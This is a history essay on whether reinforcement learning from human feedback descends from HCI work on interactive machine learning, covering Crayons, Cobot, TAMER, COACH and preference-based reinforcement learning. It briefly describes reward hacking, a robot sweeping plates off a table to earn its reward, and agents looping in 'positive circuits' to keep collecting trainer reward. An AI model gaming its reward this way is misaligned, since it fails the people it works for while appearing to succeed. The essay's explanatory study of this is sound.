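# The intellectual lineage from interactive machine learning to deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

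## Interactive machine learning, learned rewards and what counts as descent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. People look at samples of what the system does and choose the better ones, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to behave in ways the second program predicts people would prefer. RLHF is used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT. Writers on RLHF often cite as its starting point *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents in video games and simulated robotics from people's choices between short video clips. By then researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, had spent more than a decade building programs that learn from their users. Whether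 the 2017 method descends from HCI research depends on which earlier work counts as HCI and what counts as evidence of descent.

### Interactive machine learning

In ordinary applied machine learning, the people who want a model and the people who build it are usually different people who don't meet often. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), an article introducing interactive machine learning, describes a project in which machine learning specialists grouped protein structures for biochemists. The specialists brought a computed grouping to a meeting, and the biochemists objected that two proteins did not belong together, or that a group was too small. The specialists then adjusted their parameters and brought a new grouping to the next meeting.

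Interactive machine learning shortens that cycle until the user can run it alone. Amershi and colleagues define it as machine learning in which model updates are rapid (the model changes as soon as the user gives input), focused (only one aspect of the model changes) and incremental (no single update changes the model drastically). Users who see the effect of each correction immediately can steer the model by trial and error, with little or no idea of how the algorithm works.

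The usual example of interactive machine learning is Crayons, a program Fails and Olsen presented in 2003 in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*. A designer who wanted a camera to recognise hands painted a few pixels of a photograph as "skin" and a few as "background", and the program coloured in its guess for the rest. The designer painted over the mistakes, got a new guess, and repeated this until the result was good enough to use.

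Fails and Olsen designed Crayons around speed. They judged that, to stay interactive, it had to rebuild its classifier (the part that sorts pixels into classes) within one to three seconds on as many as 200,000 examples. They used decision trees because neural networks took far too long to train. They also put less weight on good performance on new data, a central aim in most machine learning, because the designer could fix the classifier in minutes if it went wrong on a new image.

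The term "interactive machine learning" is a little older than Crayons. A University of Waikato working paper, *Interactive machine learning* (Ware, Frank and colleagues, 2000), had already used it for letting users build classifiers. Fails and Olsen made it the title of their other paper on Crayons (2003), and Amershi and colleagues credit them with introducing the term to the HCI community. Credit for being first in this history is often limited to one field in this way.

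Other definitions of interactive machine learning depend on the person's role. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, the slides for an autumn 2013 course at the MIT Media Lab, Knox set two conditions: a human is in a tight loop with the learner, and the human intends to teach. Credit card fraud detection does not qualify because it lacks a tight loop. Spam filters that let people mark and unmark messages are borderline. Knox also excluded clever systems for collecting labels, because their interaction happens before any learning does. By that last test, a company that gathers a fixed batch of human judgments and only then trains on them is not doing interactive machine learning.

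### Learned rewards

When a robot learns to clean a table by reinforcement learning, its controller is called the *agent*, and the rule the agent uses to choose each action is its *policy*. After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

Writing the rule that assigns rewards is harder than it sounds. Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples, and point out that the reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors. If the designer rewards the robot for every object that disappears from the camera's view of the tabletop, a robot that sweeps the plates onto the floor earns the full reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Few people could write a formula for cleaning the table properly, even though anyone watching could see that this robot had failed.

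One way around the problem is to show the robot what to do, but a person can't easily demonstrate a movement for a machine with limbs quite different from their own. Another is to have someone watch the agent and reward it directly. This works for small tasks, but it takes too much of that person's time when the agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, as agents built on large neural networks do.

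A *reward model* reduces the number of attempts a person has to judge. It is a function fitted to predict the person's judgments of a sample of the robot's attempts. It then scores all the other attempts, and the policy trains on those scores. RLHF combines fitting the reward model with training the policy on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the version in which these two steps run side by side. The person is sent new attempts to judge as the policy improves, but the agent does not wait for the judgments and the person need not be there all the time.

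RLHF resembles Crayons in that a person responds to what the learner currently does, and the response changes what the learner does next. But a Crayons user inspects the finished product directly and can keep correcting it, whereas in RLHF the person's feedback trains a reward model, which is then used to train the policy. The reward model has to score correctly a great many attempts that nobody will ever watch, so it is mainly needed to generalise to new cases, which Fails and Olsen could treat as secondary.

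### The narrow and the wide HCI tradition

In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues place RLHF at the intersection of artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction (HCI). They trace its modern form, however, to preference-based reinforcement learning, a line of work within machine learning in which agents learn from comparisons between behaviours instead of numerical rewards. RLHF's current overlap with HCI does not by itself show that it came from HCI.

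"The HCI tradition" can also mean two things. In the narrow sense, it covers tools that let end users train models, mostly classifiers, and that were published at HCI conferences such as CHI, UIST and IUI. Examples include Crayons, CueFlik, which let people train an image classifier by picking examples, and the Wekinator, which let musicians teach a program to turn gestures into sound. The wide sense adds software agents and robots that learn from live human feedback, such as those trained with TAMER, a 2009 method for learning from a trainer's approval and disapproval.

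Researchers' own descriptions of the field give good support to the wide sense. Amershi and colleagues discuss agents that learn from human reward in the same article as Crayons, as part of one field, and Knox puts the two next to each other in his list of examples. Kaufmann and colleagues, however, describe learning from human feedback as a long-standing subfield of reinforcement learning and list TAMER among its notable early methods. Both descriptions are fair, so someone who counts all agent training by humans as HCI has already answered much of the lineage question by definition.

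Christiano and colleagues discuss TAMER in their related work section and note that it also learns a reward function, but they do not mention Crayons. If interactive machine learning is defined broadly enough to include TAMER, some connection is therefore already documented, and the question is how much it mattered. If the term covers only tools like Crayons, the connection still has to be shown, and TAMER's influence would establish it only if such tools had influenced TAMER.

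### Evidence of descent

Similarity is the easiest evidence of descent to collect, and the weakest. Two systems may resemble each other because one team read the other's work, because both read the same third source, or because the problem allows few other approaches. Kaufmann and colleagues, for example, credit preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups, led by Akrour and by Cheng, that introduced it independently in 2011.

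Amershi and colleagues gave a reason to expect more cases like that one. They noted that researchers in different fields were calling overlapping work "relevance feedback", "programming by demonstration" or "socially-guided machine learning", and warned that this mixture of terms hid progress and could lead to duplicate work. It is hard to search for another field's results without knowing its terms, so two fields with separate vocabularies can closely resemble each other even if researchers in neither have read the other's work.

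If two groups attended the same workshop, an idea could have passed between them there, but attendance alone doesn't show that it did. A shared researcher is better evidence, since people carry what they know from one project to the next. Knox is the clearest case on the HCI side. He wrote his dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin on learning from human-generated reward and then moved to the MIT Media Lab. The guest lecturers on his 2013 course included Rebecca Fiebrink, who built the Wekinator, and Ashish Kapoor, who built a tool for adjusting a classifier's errors by hand. In 2014 Knox co-authored *Power to the People*. By then the narrow tradition and the work on agents were clearly in contact. That doesn't establish that anything from the narrow side reached OpenAI or DeepMind, since even a person who knows two bodies of work may use only one of them in a given project.

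A citation shows that at least one author knew of the earlier work by the time of publication, but it doesn't show how much that work influenced the paper. In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) asked 9,380 authors about 17,154 references in their papers from 2015. Respondents said that about 54% of the references had a minor or very minor influence on their research choices, roughly equivalent to adding a sentence to the discussion. They reported a major influence for only 17.6%, meaning that the reference shaped a core part of the paper, such as the choice of method, or motivated the whole project.

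The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence rose with its citation count, from about 6% for one with a single citation to about 16% for one with a thousand. These figures come from self-reports in 15 fields that did not include computer science as such, so they may not carry over exactly to machine learning conferences. But it is probably still true there that a typical citation, without other evidence, is more likely than not to reflect a minor influence.

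Timing is part of the reason, because a paper can shape a project only if the researchers find it early enough. Teplitskiy and colleagues listed "drafting the manuscript" and the review process among the stages when researchers might discover a paper. Authors often write the related-work section after the method exists, and they may fill it with papers that they or a reviewer found in the last few weeks.

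A missing citation is no more reliable as evidence about influence than a citation is. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010), in *Problems of citation analysis*, studied the content of articles in biogeography, the science of where species live, and found that the articles did not cite most of the influences on them. Biogeography is only one field, and it is far from machine learning, but the finding is enough to block the inference from "they did not cite Crayons" to "Crayons had no effect on them".

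A stated debt is stronger evidence than a bare citation because the authors say how they think their work resembles the earlier work. Christiano and colleagues are unusually careful about this, writing that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as Akrour's work, that their way of eliciting feedback "closely follows" a 2012 paper by Wilson and others, and that the algorithms in several experiments with live human feedback, including TAMER, are "less similar". These statements are excellent evidence of which earlier work most resembled theirs, but they don't establish influence, because an author can write "follows" about a paper that the team discovered after its own system was running, and mean only that the other paper came first.

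The best documentary evidence of descent is a technique that one can trace from paper to paper, and its arbitrary details are the most useful for tracing it. Christiano and colleagues turn people's choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two hidden scores into the probability that a person prefers one item to the other. The model dates from 1952, and any team that works with paired comparisons can take it from the statistics literature, so two papers that share it need not share anything else. They also assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which is an arbitrary figure. If a later team made the same allowance in the same place, it very probably got it from Christiano and colleagues, directly or indirectly.

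### Influence and counterfactual dependence

Even a perfect trail of this kind would establish only that the earlier method influenced the later one, not whether the later one needed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates the difference with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. Her shot caused the death, but the death did not depend on it, because the second assassin would otherwise have fired and the dictator would still have died.

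In intellectual history, a work often influences a result that another work would have led to anyway. Suppose a researcher learned from TAMER that a program can learn a reward function from a person's feedback. TAMER would then have influenced whatever that researcher built. But if the researcher would have learned the same lesson from one of Akrour's papers a month later, the result did not depend on TAMER, or depended on it only for its date and some of its details. Date and details still matter, because counterfactual dependence, as a historian needs the idea, covers results that would have come later or in a different form as well as those that would never have come at all.

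David Lewis's 1973 theory of causation helps to make such questions precise by holding the past fixed up to the moment when the imagined change occurs. To ask about a world without interactive machine learning at HCI conferences, one removes that work and leaves the rest of history as it stood, including statistics and reinforcement learning. Lewis also allowed for chance, so that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. That suits this case, because nobody can rerun the years before 2017 and we can only judge the odds.

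If the HCI tradition had never existed, whether TAMER would be missing too again depends on the sense of "HCI tradition". The wide sense includes TAMER, but removing only the narrow tradition would remove TAMER only if it depended on that work. A causal chain from Crayons through TAMER to the 2017 paper would need evidence at each link. Even that evidence would not automatically make Crayons a cause of the 2017 paper, since philosophers disagree about whether a cause of a cause is always a cause of the final effect.

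## Agents trained by live human feedback, 2001 to early 2017

TAMER belongs to a line of research on agents that people train while watching them act. Cobot, one of the first of these agents, began learning from users' rewards in May 2000, three years before Fails and Olsen presented their image classifier, Crayons. Cobot and several later agents used a person's approval directly as their reward. TAMER instead learned to predict that approval, and a few years later its designers used the predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning, as RLHF does.

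### Cobot

Cobot was a program that took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users wandered around an imaginary mansion and chatted. It was already popular as a source of statistics about who talked to whom. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues then let it speak unprompted (*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, 2000). They chose reinforcement learning because nobody could write rules for when a remark would be welcome.

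Every few minutes Cobot picked one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic (in four ways), start a "roll call" (a local word game, in two versions), comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. Users trained it with two commands, reward and punish. Hugs and spankings, which LambdaMOO users already gave each other, counted as weaker feedback. Cobot credited feedback to its latest action. This was reasonable because actions came minutes apart, but users sometimes rewarded an ordinary reply that had nothing to do with the learning.

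Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 of them gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one, "User M", gave it 594 times. Isbell and colleagues had expected this imbalance, so they had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and combine the policies of whoever was in the room.

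For most users the policy stayed close to random, since they had given Cobot too little to learn from. Training worked much better for a few dedicated users. User M liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for User M chose them 99% of the time. User S preferred comments on the mood of the room, and Cobot's policy for User S chose those 38% of the time, against 11% under random choice. When either of them entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that person's taste.

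The average reward nevertheless fell over the five months. The novelty had probably worn off for some users, but User M and User S also gave less feedback as Cobot learned what they liked, apparently because they saw no need to keep rewarding it. Falling reward ordinarily means that a reinforcement learning agent is getting worse, but with human trainers it can mean that they are satisfied, so Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward was a poor measure of success. An agent that learns directly from feedback also cannot tell whether a trainer who gives none is satisfied or absent.

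### How people use a reward signal

At the MIT Media Lab, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal studied the trainers more closely. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested the assumption behind agents like Cobot, that reward from a person works like the reward in a standard reinforcement learning problem.

Their platform was Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which the player teaches a simulated robot to do a cooking task by giving it reward and punishment in real time. The robot used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. The robot's reward was the sum of the player's feedback and the game's own reward.

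The players' rewards differed from a standard reward signal. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal report in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning* that people changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the robot learned, and that they used reward to guide future actions as well as to give feedback on past ones. For example, a player might give a reward while the robot is standing in front of the right bowl, meaning "use that one". Q-learning would credit the reward to the robot's previous action, so the robot would learn something the player never meant to teach.

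Thomaz and Breazeal then redesigned the learner around these habits. In follow-up studies with 200 people, modified versions of the game and a physical robot called Leonardo, the robot learned better when people could guide its exploration, and people taught better when they could see what the robot was unsure about. Treating positive and negative feedback differently also made learning more efficient. Adding a separate button for encouragement made people less likely to use the reward for that purpose. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page, an agent designed around how people naturally teach learned more quickly and effectively.

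These findings came from one simulated task and a few variants, but they made it hard to defend the basic assumption that every button press is a fixed measure of quality. If people use reward to guide, encourage and evaluate at once, an algorithm built on that assumption will misinterpret some of the presses.

### TAMER

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin, first described TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2008. They reported that a person could use it to teach an agent to clear more than 50 lines a game in Tetris by its third game. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gave a fuller account. Knox and Stone took the word "shaping" from the psychologist B.F. Skinner's work on animals, where it means rewarding behaviour that comes closer and closer to what the trainer wants.

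A TAMER trainer watches the agent and presses one key for good behavior and another for bad. The agent gets no other reward, so the trainer alone decides what counts as success.

An ordinary reward function may reward an agent only at the end of a game, so the agent has to work out which of its hundreds of earlier moves earned the reward. Knox and Stone started from the observation that an attentive person can judge a move when it happens, with its later consequences already in mind. Each judgment can therefore label a recent action, and predicting the label is a supervised learning problem, in which a program learns from labelled examples.

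They write the person's feedback as a function *H*(*s*, *a*), the reward the trainer would give for action *a* in state *s*. The agent learns an approximation, *Ĥ*, and repeats the same few steps many times:

1. It collects any feedback *h* since the previous time step.
2. If there is feedback, it compares *h* with what *Ĥ* predicted and adjusts *Ĥ* to reduce the error. If there is none, it leaves *Ĥ* alone.
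3. It looks at the current state *s* and computes *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) for each available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, *a* = argmaxₐ *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*).

The second step handles silence from trainers, which had made Cobot's results hard to interpret. Knox and Stone skip the update when there is no feedback, because the trainer may not be paying attention or may have left satisfied. The agent can then keep acting on its latest model of what the trainer wants.

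An agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted reward can still try new actions. A trainer who dislikes the agent's choice keeps punishing it until its predicted reward drops below that of some other action, which the agent then tries. This fails if there is a good action that the trainer doesn't know about, since the trainer has no reason to push the agent towards it.

#### Credit for a delayed key press

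People need time to react. This delay hardly mattered in Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece a second. In Mountain Car, the other test task, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so it had already taken another action by the time the trainer pressed a key.

Knox and Stone handle this with a probability distribution over the trainer's delay. If *f*(*x*) is the probability density for a delay of *x* seconds, an action that began *t₂* seconds before the key press and ended *t₁* seconds before it gets credit equal to the integral of *f* from *t₁* to *t₂*. This credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to that action, and the credits for all actions add up to 1. For Mountain Car, they assumed that the delay was uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds.

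In an example with invented times and actions, the trainer presses "good" (*h* = +1) while the agent pushes a car left and right. The credit for each push is the time it spends inside the window, divided by the window's length of 0.4 seconds.

| Push | Seconds before the key press | Seconds inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (latest) | 0 to 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
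| Right | 0.25 to 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Right | 0.40 to 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Left | 0.55 to 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

Pushing right gets 0.75 of the credit in total and pushing left gets 0.25. Suppose the model does not use the car's position and currently predicts a reward of 0.4 for right and 0.2 for left. Its prediction for this key press is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.35, so the error is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. With a step size of 0.1, the value for right rises by 0.1 × 0.65 × 0.75, to about 0.449, and the value for left rises by 0.1 × 0.65 × 0.25, to about 0.216. The value for left, the wrong action, has also risen, but right has gained three times as much, and further key presses will tend to widen the gap. The real model also used the car's position and speed, so it could learn that a push is good in one place and bad in another.

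#### The original experiments

Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program, and none of them knew how the agent learned. Knox and Stone told Tetris trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes for the real experiment.

By their third game, TAMER's Tetris agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines a game. Among earlier methods that learn by predicting rewards, the nearest rival cleared 5 lines at that point and needed about 120 games to reach 50. With enough practice, however, methods without a trainer did far better, and one averaged 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. The figures for the other methods come from other researchers' papers, so the systems differed in more than whether they had a trainer, but the gap in early learning is too large for those other differences to matter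 much.

Most of the Tetris trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. The agents kept playing as they had learned to.

In Mountain Car, the agent has to rock a car back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to reach the top. Knox and Stone ran their own comparison on this task with Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Throughout the twenty episodes, the TAMER agents on average beat a version of Sarsa tuned for early results. They beat a version tuned for longer training only in the first five episodes, and the two were about level after that. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better, but four people are too few to establish much.

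### From predicted approval to a reward function

In 2009, TAMER learned a reward model, *H*, and picked the action with the highest predicted approval. Unlike RLHF, it did not add up the approval it could expect later. Knox and Stone had considered giving *H* to a reinforcement learning algorithm in place of its reward function, but dismissed this as "unnecessary extra computation" because *H* already determined which action to take.

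The drawback is that the trainer has to judge every kind of move and its long-term consequences correctly. In a demonstration paper, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) wrote that such a trainer "must micromanage the agent's behavior". An agent that pursued long-term reward would be easier to train, if it worked, because once it knew what the trainer wanted, it could work out how to achieve it by itself.

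Knox and Stone began testing this in work they presented at a robotics symposium in 2012, and got it to work in a paper for IUI, a conference on intelligent user interfaces. Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, kept TAMER's credit assignment and its model of human reward but replaced the choice of action. The output of the model became the reward function for a reinforcement learning algorithm, which looked for the policy with the largest sum

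Σₜ γᵗ *Ĥ*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*).

The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, as in the original TAMER. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found that earlier projects had used unusually low discount factors (γ). Cobot had used 0.7 and Thomaz and Breazeal 0.75, whereas γ is rarely below 0.9 when a program supplies the reward. Knox and Stone suspected that the designers had unknowingly been avoiding a problem caused by trainers who give more positive than negative reward.

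People tend to give more reward than punishment. If a trainer gives a robot +1 for each of three moves towards a goal and −1 for the move that takes it back to the start, each lap of this loop earns +2. When reaching the goal ends the task, it also ends the rewards, so a robot trained to maximize long-term reward does best to repeat the loop forever. Knox and Stone called such loops "positive circuits", and in their 2012 experiment two thirds of the trainers created at least one.

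Knox and Stone addressed this by returning the agent to the start each time it reached the goal, so that finishing the task no longer cut off its rewards. They tested the change on a 30-cell grid where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Trainers recruited online taught a "Kermitbot" to find water, and each value of γ had 20 to 23 usable trainers. The agents with γ = 0.99 now learned as well as those that discounted future reward more heavily. According to Knox and Stone, nobody had previously trained an agent from human reward with so little discounting.

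Knox and Stone then tested whether the successful agents had learned more than a route. Started from each of ten cells off the best path, 18 of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 reached the goal every time. When an obstacle blocked the path, 9 of the 19 found another way round. Only one of 14 agents with γ = 0.9 did so, and none with a lower value. The groups are small, and in the first test the agents with γ = 0.99 may have benefited from seeing more of the grid during training. Still, the obstacle result is hard to explain unless some of these agents had learned where the goal was as well as how to get there. Knox and Stone pointed out that such an agent might one day find a much better policy than any its trainer had in mind.

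RLHF combines a reward model with reinforcement learning in broadly the same way, but Knox and Stone's version relied on the task being tiny. The agent updated its estimates for all 30 cells about 40 times per move, which is impossible in a task with millions of states. When Knox and Stone made the agent concentrate on nearby cells, as it would have to in a larger task, the average time to first reach the goal rose from 93 steps to 272. In their demonstration paper, they acknowledged that plain TAMER was still better at many complex tasks. *Deep TAMER*, by Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, extended plain TAMER to high-dimensional states only in September 2017, after the human preferences paper had appeared.

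### Feedback without a stand-in for the trainer

Other researchers continued to train agents without a reward model. In 2011 Patrick Pilarski and colleagues used human reward to train a controller for an artificial arm, whose wearer knows what it should do but can't program it. They used an actor-critic method, in which one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions and the other (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. When the outcome is better than the critic estimated, the actor becomes more likely to repeat what it did. The discount factor γ was 0.99 per step, and the controller acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its value.

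A critic also predicts human reward, but it cannot do the job of a reward model like TAMER's, which can keep scoring new actions after the trainer leaves. A critic only estimates future rewards and needs actual rewards to learn from, so if the trainer leaves and the program counts silence as zero, the critic's estimates gradually fall towards zero.

COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in early 2017, has no reward model because its designers found that people's feedback on an action depends on how well the agent is currently doing. A dog owner might praise a puppy for a clumsy sit and ignore the same sit a month later. A model *H*(*s*, *a*) cannot represent this change, since it assigns the same value to an action in a given state regardless of who performs it or when.

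COACH therefore treats feedback as a judgment of how much better or worse an action was than the agent's usual behaviour. If *f* is the feedback, π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, and θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, the basic update is

θ ← θ + α *f* ∇ log π(*a*|*s*),

where α is the step size. In words, praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. Once the agent reliably does the right thing, that action is no better than its usual behaviour, so the feedback should fade to nothing. User M and User S had treated Cobot in much the same way.

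Knox and Stone had seen part of this problem in 2009. They called the trainer's reward function a "moving target", because trainers probably raise their standards as the agent improves, and they recommended learning methods that could adapt to such changes. These methods help while the trainer is present, but a model that has to be updated as the trainer's standards change can go out of date once the feedback stops. COACH avoids this by storing no such model, but it learns only while someone is giving feedback.

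### What this branch took from HCI

Peter Stone worked on both Cobot and TAMER. The title page of the 2001 conference version of the Cobot paper, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, lists him at AT&T Labs. He later supervised Knox's doctorate in Texas and co-wrote the TAMER papers.

In their 2009 paper, Knox and Stone cite Cobot as evidence that a trainer's standards shift, which is one of their reasons for choosing a learning method that updates step by step. They also cite Cobot and the work of Thomaz and Breazeal as systems that use human feedback directly as reward, and say that TAMER differs by modeling the trainer. This discussion is stronger evidence of influence than a citation alone, but it does not show that TAMER needed Cobot. Stone had also worked on a system for giving a reinforcement learner advice in plain English, published in 2004, and could have come to human teaching from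 there.

The researchers in this branch continued to collaborate across projects. Knox joined Breazeal's group at the MIT Media Lab, according to Robohub's *Brad Knox* profile. Before that, he had worked with Breazeal and Stone on *Learning from feedback on actions past and intended* (2012), which dealt with feedback that people mean for the agent's next action. Thomaz and Breazeal had noticed this habit in Sophie's Kitchen. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013), co-authored by Isbell and Thomaz from the Cobot and Sophie projects, proposed another way to combine human feedback with reinforcement learning.

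Citations of Crayons and similar tools are much harder to find. None of the 18 references in the 2009 TAMER paper is about a tool with which end users train a classifier. Ten are about agents or robots that learn from people or from prior knowledge, including two on clicker training for artificial dogs. Six are about reinforcement learning or playing Tetris, and the other two are a textbook on animal learning and a psychological study of reaction times. Cobot could not have drawn on Crayons because it came first.

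Knox's 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, includes two psychological studies of how trainers behave. Knox and Stone describe its survey of earlier work as covering the teaching of sequential tasks. An image classifier would fall outside that scope, though the survey could still mention one in passing.

HCI vocabulary appears in this branch only later. The 2009 paper's keywords include "shaping" and "human teachers", and the 2013 paper adds "end-user programming" and "interactive machine learning". Knox and Stone wrote the 2013 paper for an HCI conference, where such keywords help a paper find its readers, and a year later Knox was writing with HCI researchers. But by 2013 TAMER was already four or five years old, and the use of its model as a reward function had first appeared at the robotics symposium in 2012.

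The tools could still have had an influence that the references don't show, through talks or a general sense that users should be able to teach machines. Even the interest in how trainers behave, which looks most like HCI, has a closer source in Thomaz and Breazeal's experiments with robots. On this evidence, TAMER probably did not depend on the narrow HCI tradition and would have appeared in much the same form without Crayons.

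## Preference-based reinforcement learning within machine learning, 2011 to 2016

TAMER's trainers judged an agent's moves one at a time, whereas the methods that Christiano and colleagues named as their closest models used choices between two behaviours. Machine learning researchers developed these methods, and two groups published early versions in 2011 at ECML PKDD, a large European conference on machine learning and data mining.

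### Ranking whole demonstrations

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train swarms of many small, unreliable robots that produce a result together. An engineer may know what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot has to do, and so can neither write a reward for one robot nor demonstrate the right behaviour. They assumed only that an expert could watch two demonstrations and tell which was better.

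Their method repeats four steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The expert ranks the demonstration against earlier ones.
3. A program fits a scoring function to all the rankings so far.
4. The robot tries out new policies, scores them with this function, and picks the next one to demonstrate.

The policy was a small neural network with 121 adjustable weights. Predicting the expert's rankings directly from those weights hardly worked, because a tiny change in them can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and end up somewhere else entirely. Akrour and colleagues therefore described each demonstration by what the robot sensed and did. The program groups similar sensor and motor readings into states, and records the fraction of time μᵢ that the robot spent in each state *i*. The score is a weighted sum,

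*J*(μ) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ μᵢ.

The program searches for the smallest weights *w* that score each preferred demonstration at least one point higher than the one it was preferred to, with a penalty for any ranking the weights fail to match.

In an invented example, a robot has only two states, "near a wall" and "in the open". It spends 60% of its time near a wall in demonstration A and 20% in demonstration B, and the expert prefers B. Ignoring the penalty, the smallest weights that put B one point ahead are −1.25 for "near a wall" and +1.25 for "in the open". A then scores −0.25 and B scores 0.75. A new policy that spends 5% of its time near a wall scores 1.125, which the robot can calculate without asking anyone.

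Since μ gives the share of time the robot spends in each state, *J* is in effect the average weight of the states it passes through. The weights act as a reward for being in each state, even though the expert judged only whole demonstrations.

To find new policies, the program made random changes to the best network, ran the robot with each variant, and kept the one with the highest sum of its score and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Without the bonus, reaching new states would not have raised a variant's score, because states that no demonstration had visited had a weight of zero. In a maze-crossing task, the robot tried 70 variants between demonstrations.

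The robot reached the end of the maze after 39 demonstrations on average. The same search needed 140 when it used the expert's preferences directly instead of a scoring function. When two robots had to explore an arena together, the scoring function sped up learning about tenfold. All of these experiments ran in a simulator, with a rule in place of a human expert. For example, a rule gave a higher rank to the robot that got closer to the goal. The results therefore show how few reliable rankings the method needs, but not whether people could supply them.

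### Ranking single actions

In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) objected to numerical rewards. An earlier project on planning chemotherapy had given a patient's death a reward of −60, a number they considered arbitrary. They wanted agents to be able to learn from qualitative feedback, such as an expert's remark that one action would have been better than another.

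Their method starts from a sample of states. In each state, a simulator tries every available action several times, following the current policy after each try. If one action leads to clearly better results than another, the program records that preference. It then trains a *label ranker*, which has a small classifier for each pair of actions and ranks the actions by adding up the classifiers' votes. The new policy takes the top-ranked action in each state, and the procedure starts again with that policy.

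An older version of this procedure learned from a state only if one action beat all the others. Cheng and colleagues used every pair of actions with a clear winner, so their method could also learn from states where two actions tied for best. They tested it on pole balancing and Mountain Car, with 3 to 17 available actions. As the number of actions grew, the older method succeeded less often, while theirs succeeded about as often as before.

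For the chemotherapy problem, they used no numerical reward. If a simulated patient survived under both treatments being compared, they preferred one only if it did at least as well as the other on both tumour size and toxicity. If one treatment shrank the tumour more but was more toxic, they left the pair unranked. Standard reinforcement learning cannot leave a pair unranked, because a numerical reward puts every outcome on one scale.

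Cheng and colleagues mentioned human experts as a possible source of preferences but did not use them. The simulator produced every comparison, using ordinary numerical rewards in the pole and car tasks.

### How far the two groups made the same discovery

Kaufmann and colleagues describe the two 2011 papers as independent. Consistent with this, neither paper cites the other. Both appeared in the same volume of conference proceedings, so neither group could have started from the other's published paper. They might still have heard of each other's work informally.

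They shared a fairly general finding, that an agent can learn from comparisons when it lacks a meaningful numerical reward. Preference learning was already a field by then, and Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, who helped write the Cheng paper, had edited a book on it in 2010. Combining it with reinforcement learning was probably an obvious next step for people who knew both.

The two methods have little else in common, though. Only Akrour and colleagues had an expert in the loop and used a learned score in place of the expert between questions, as in RLHF. The coincidence is therefore good evidence that someone would soon have trained agents from comparisons, but weaker evidence that someone else would soon have learned a reward from people's choices.

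### Picbreeder and the design tools of Brochu and colleagues

People were already using comparisons to steer programs outside robotics. Christiano and colleagues cite several examples, including Picbreeder and an animation design tool.

Picbreeder, a website that Jimmy Secretan and colleagues presented at the HCI conference CHI in 2008, let visitors breed pictures. A visitor picked the most appealing pictures from a screenful, the program generated variations on them, and the visitor picked again. Other visitors could continue breeding from the result. This method is called interactive evolution because a person's choices take the place of natural selection.

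Picbreeder did not learn a model of its visitors' taste, so every step required another human choice. The maze search that relied directly on the expert also needed repeated human input, in the form of 140 demonstrations. Picbreeder's visitors, however, could judge a picture at a glance.

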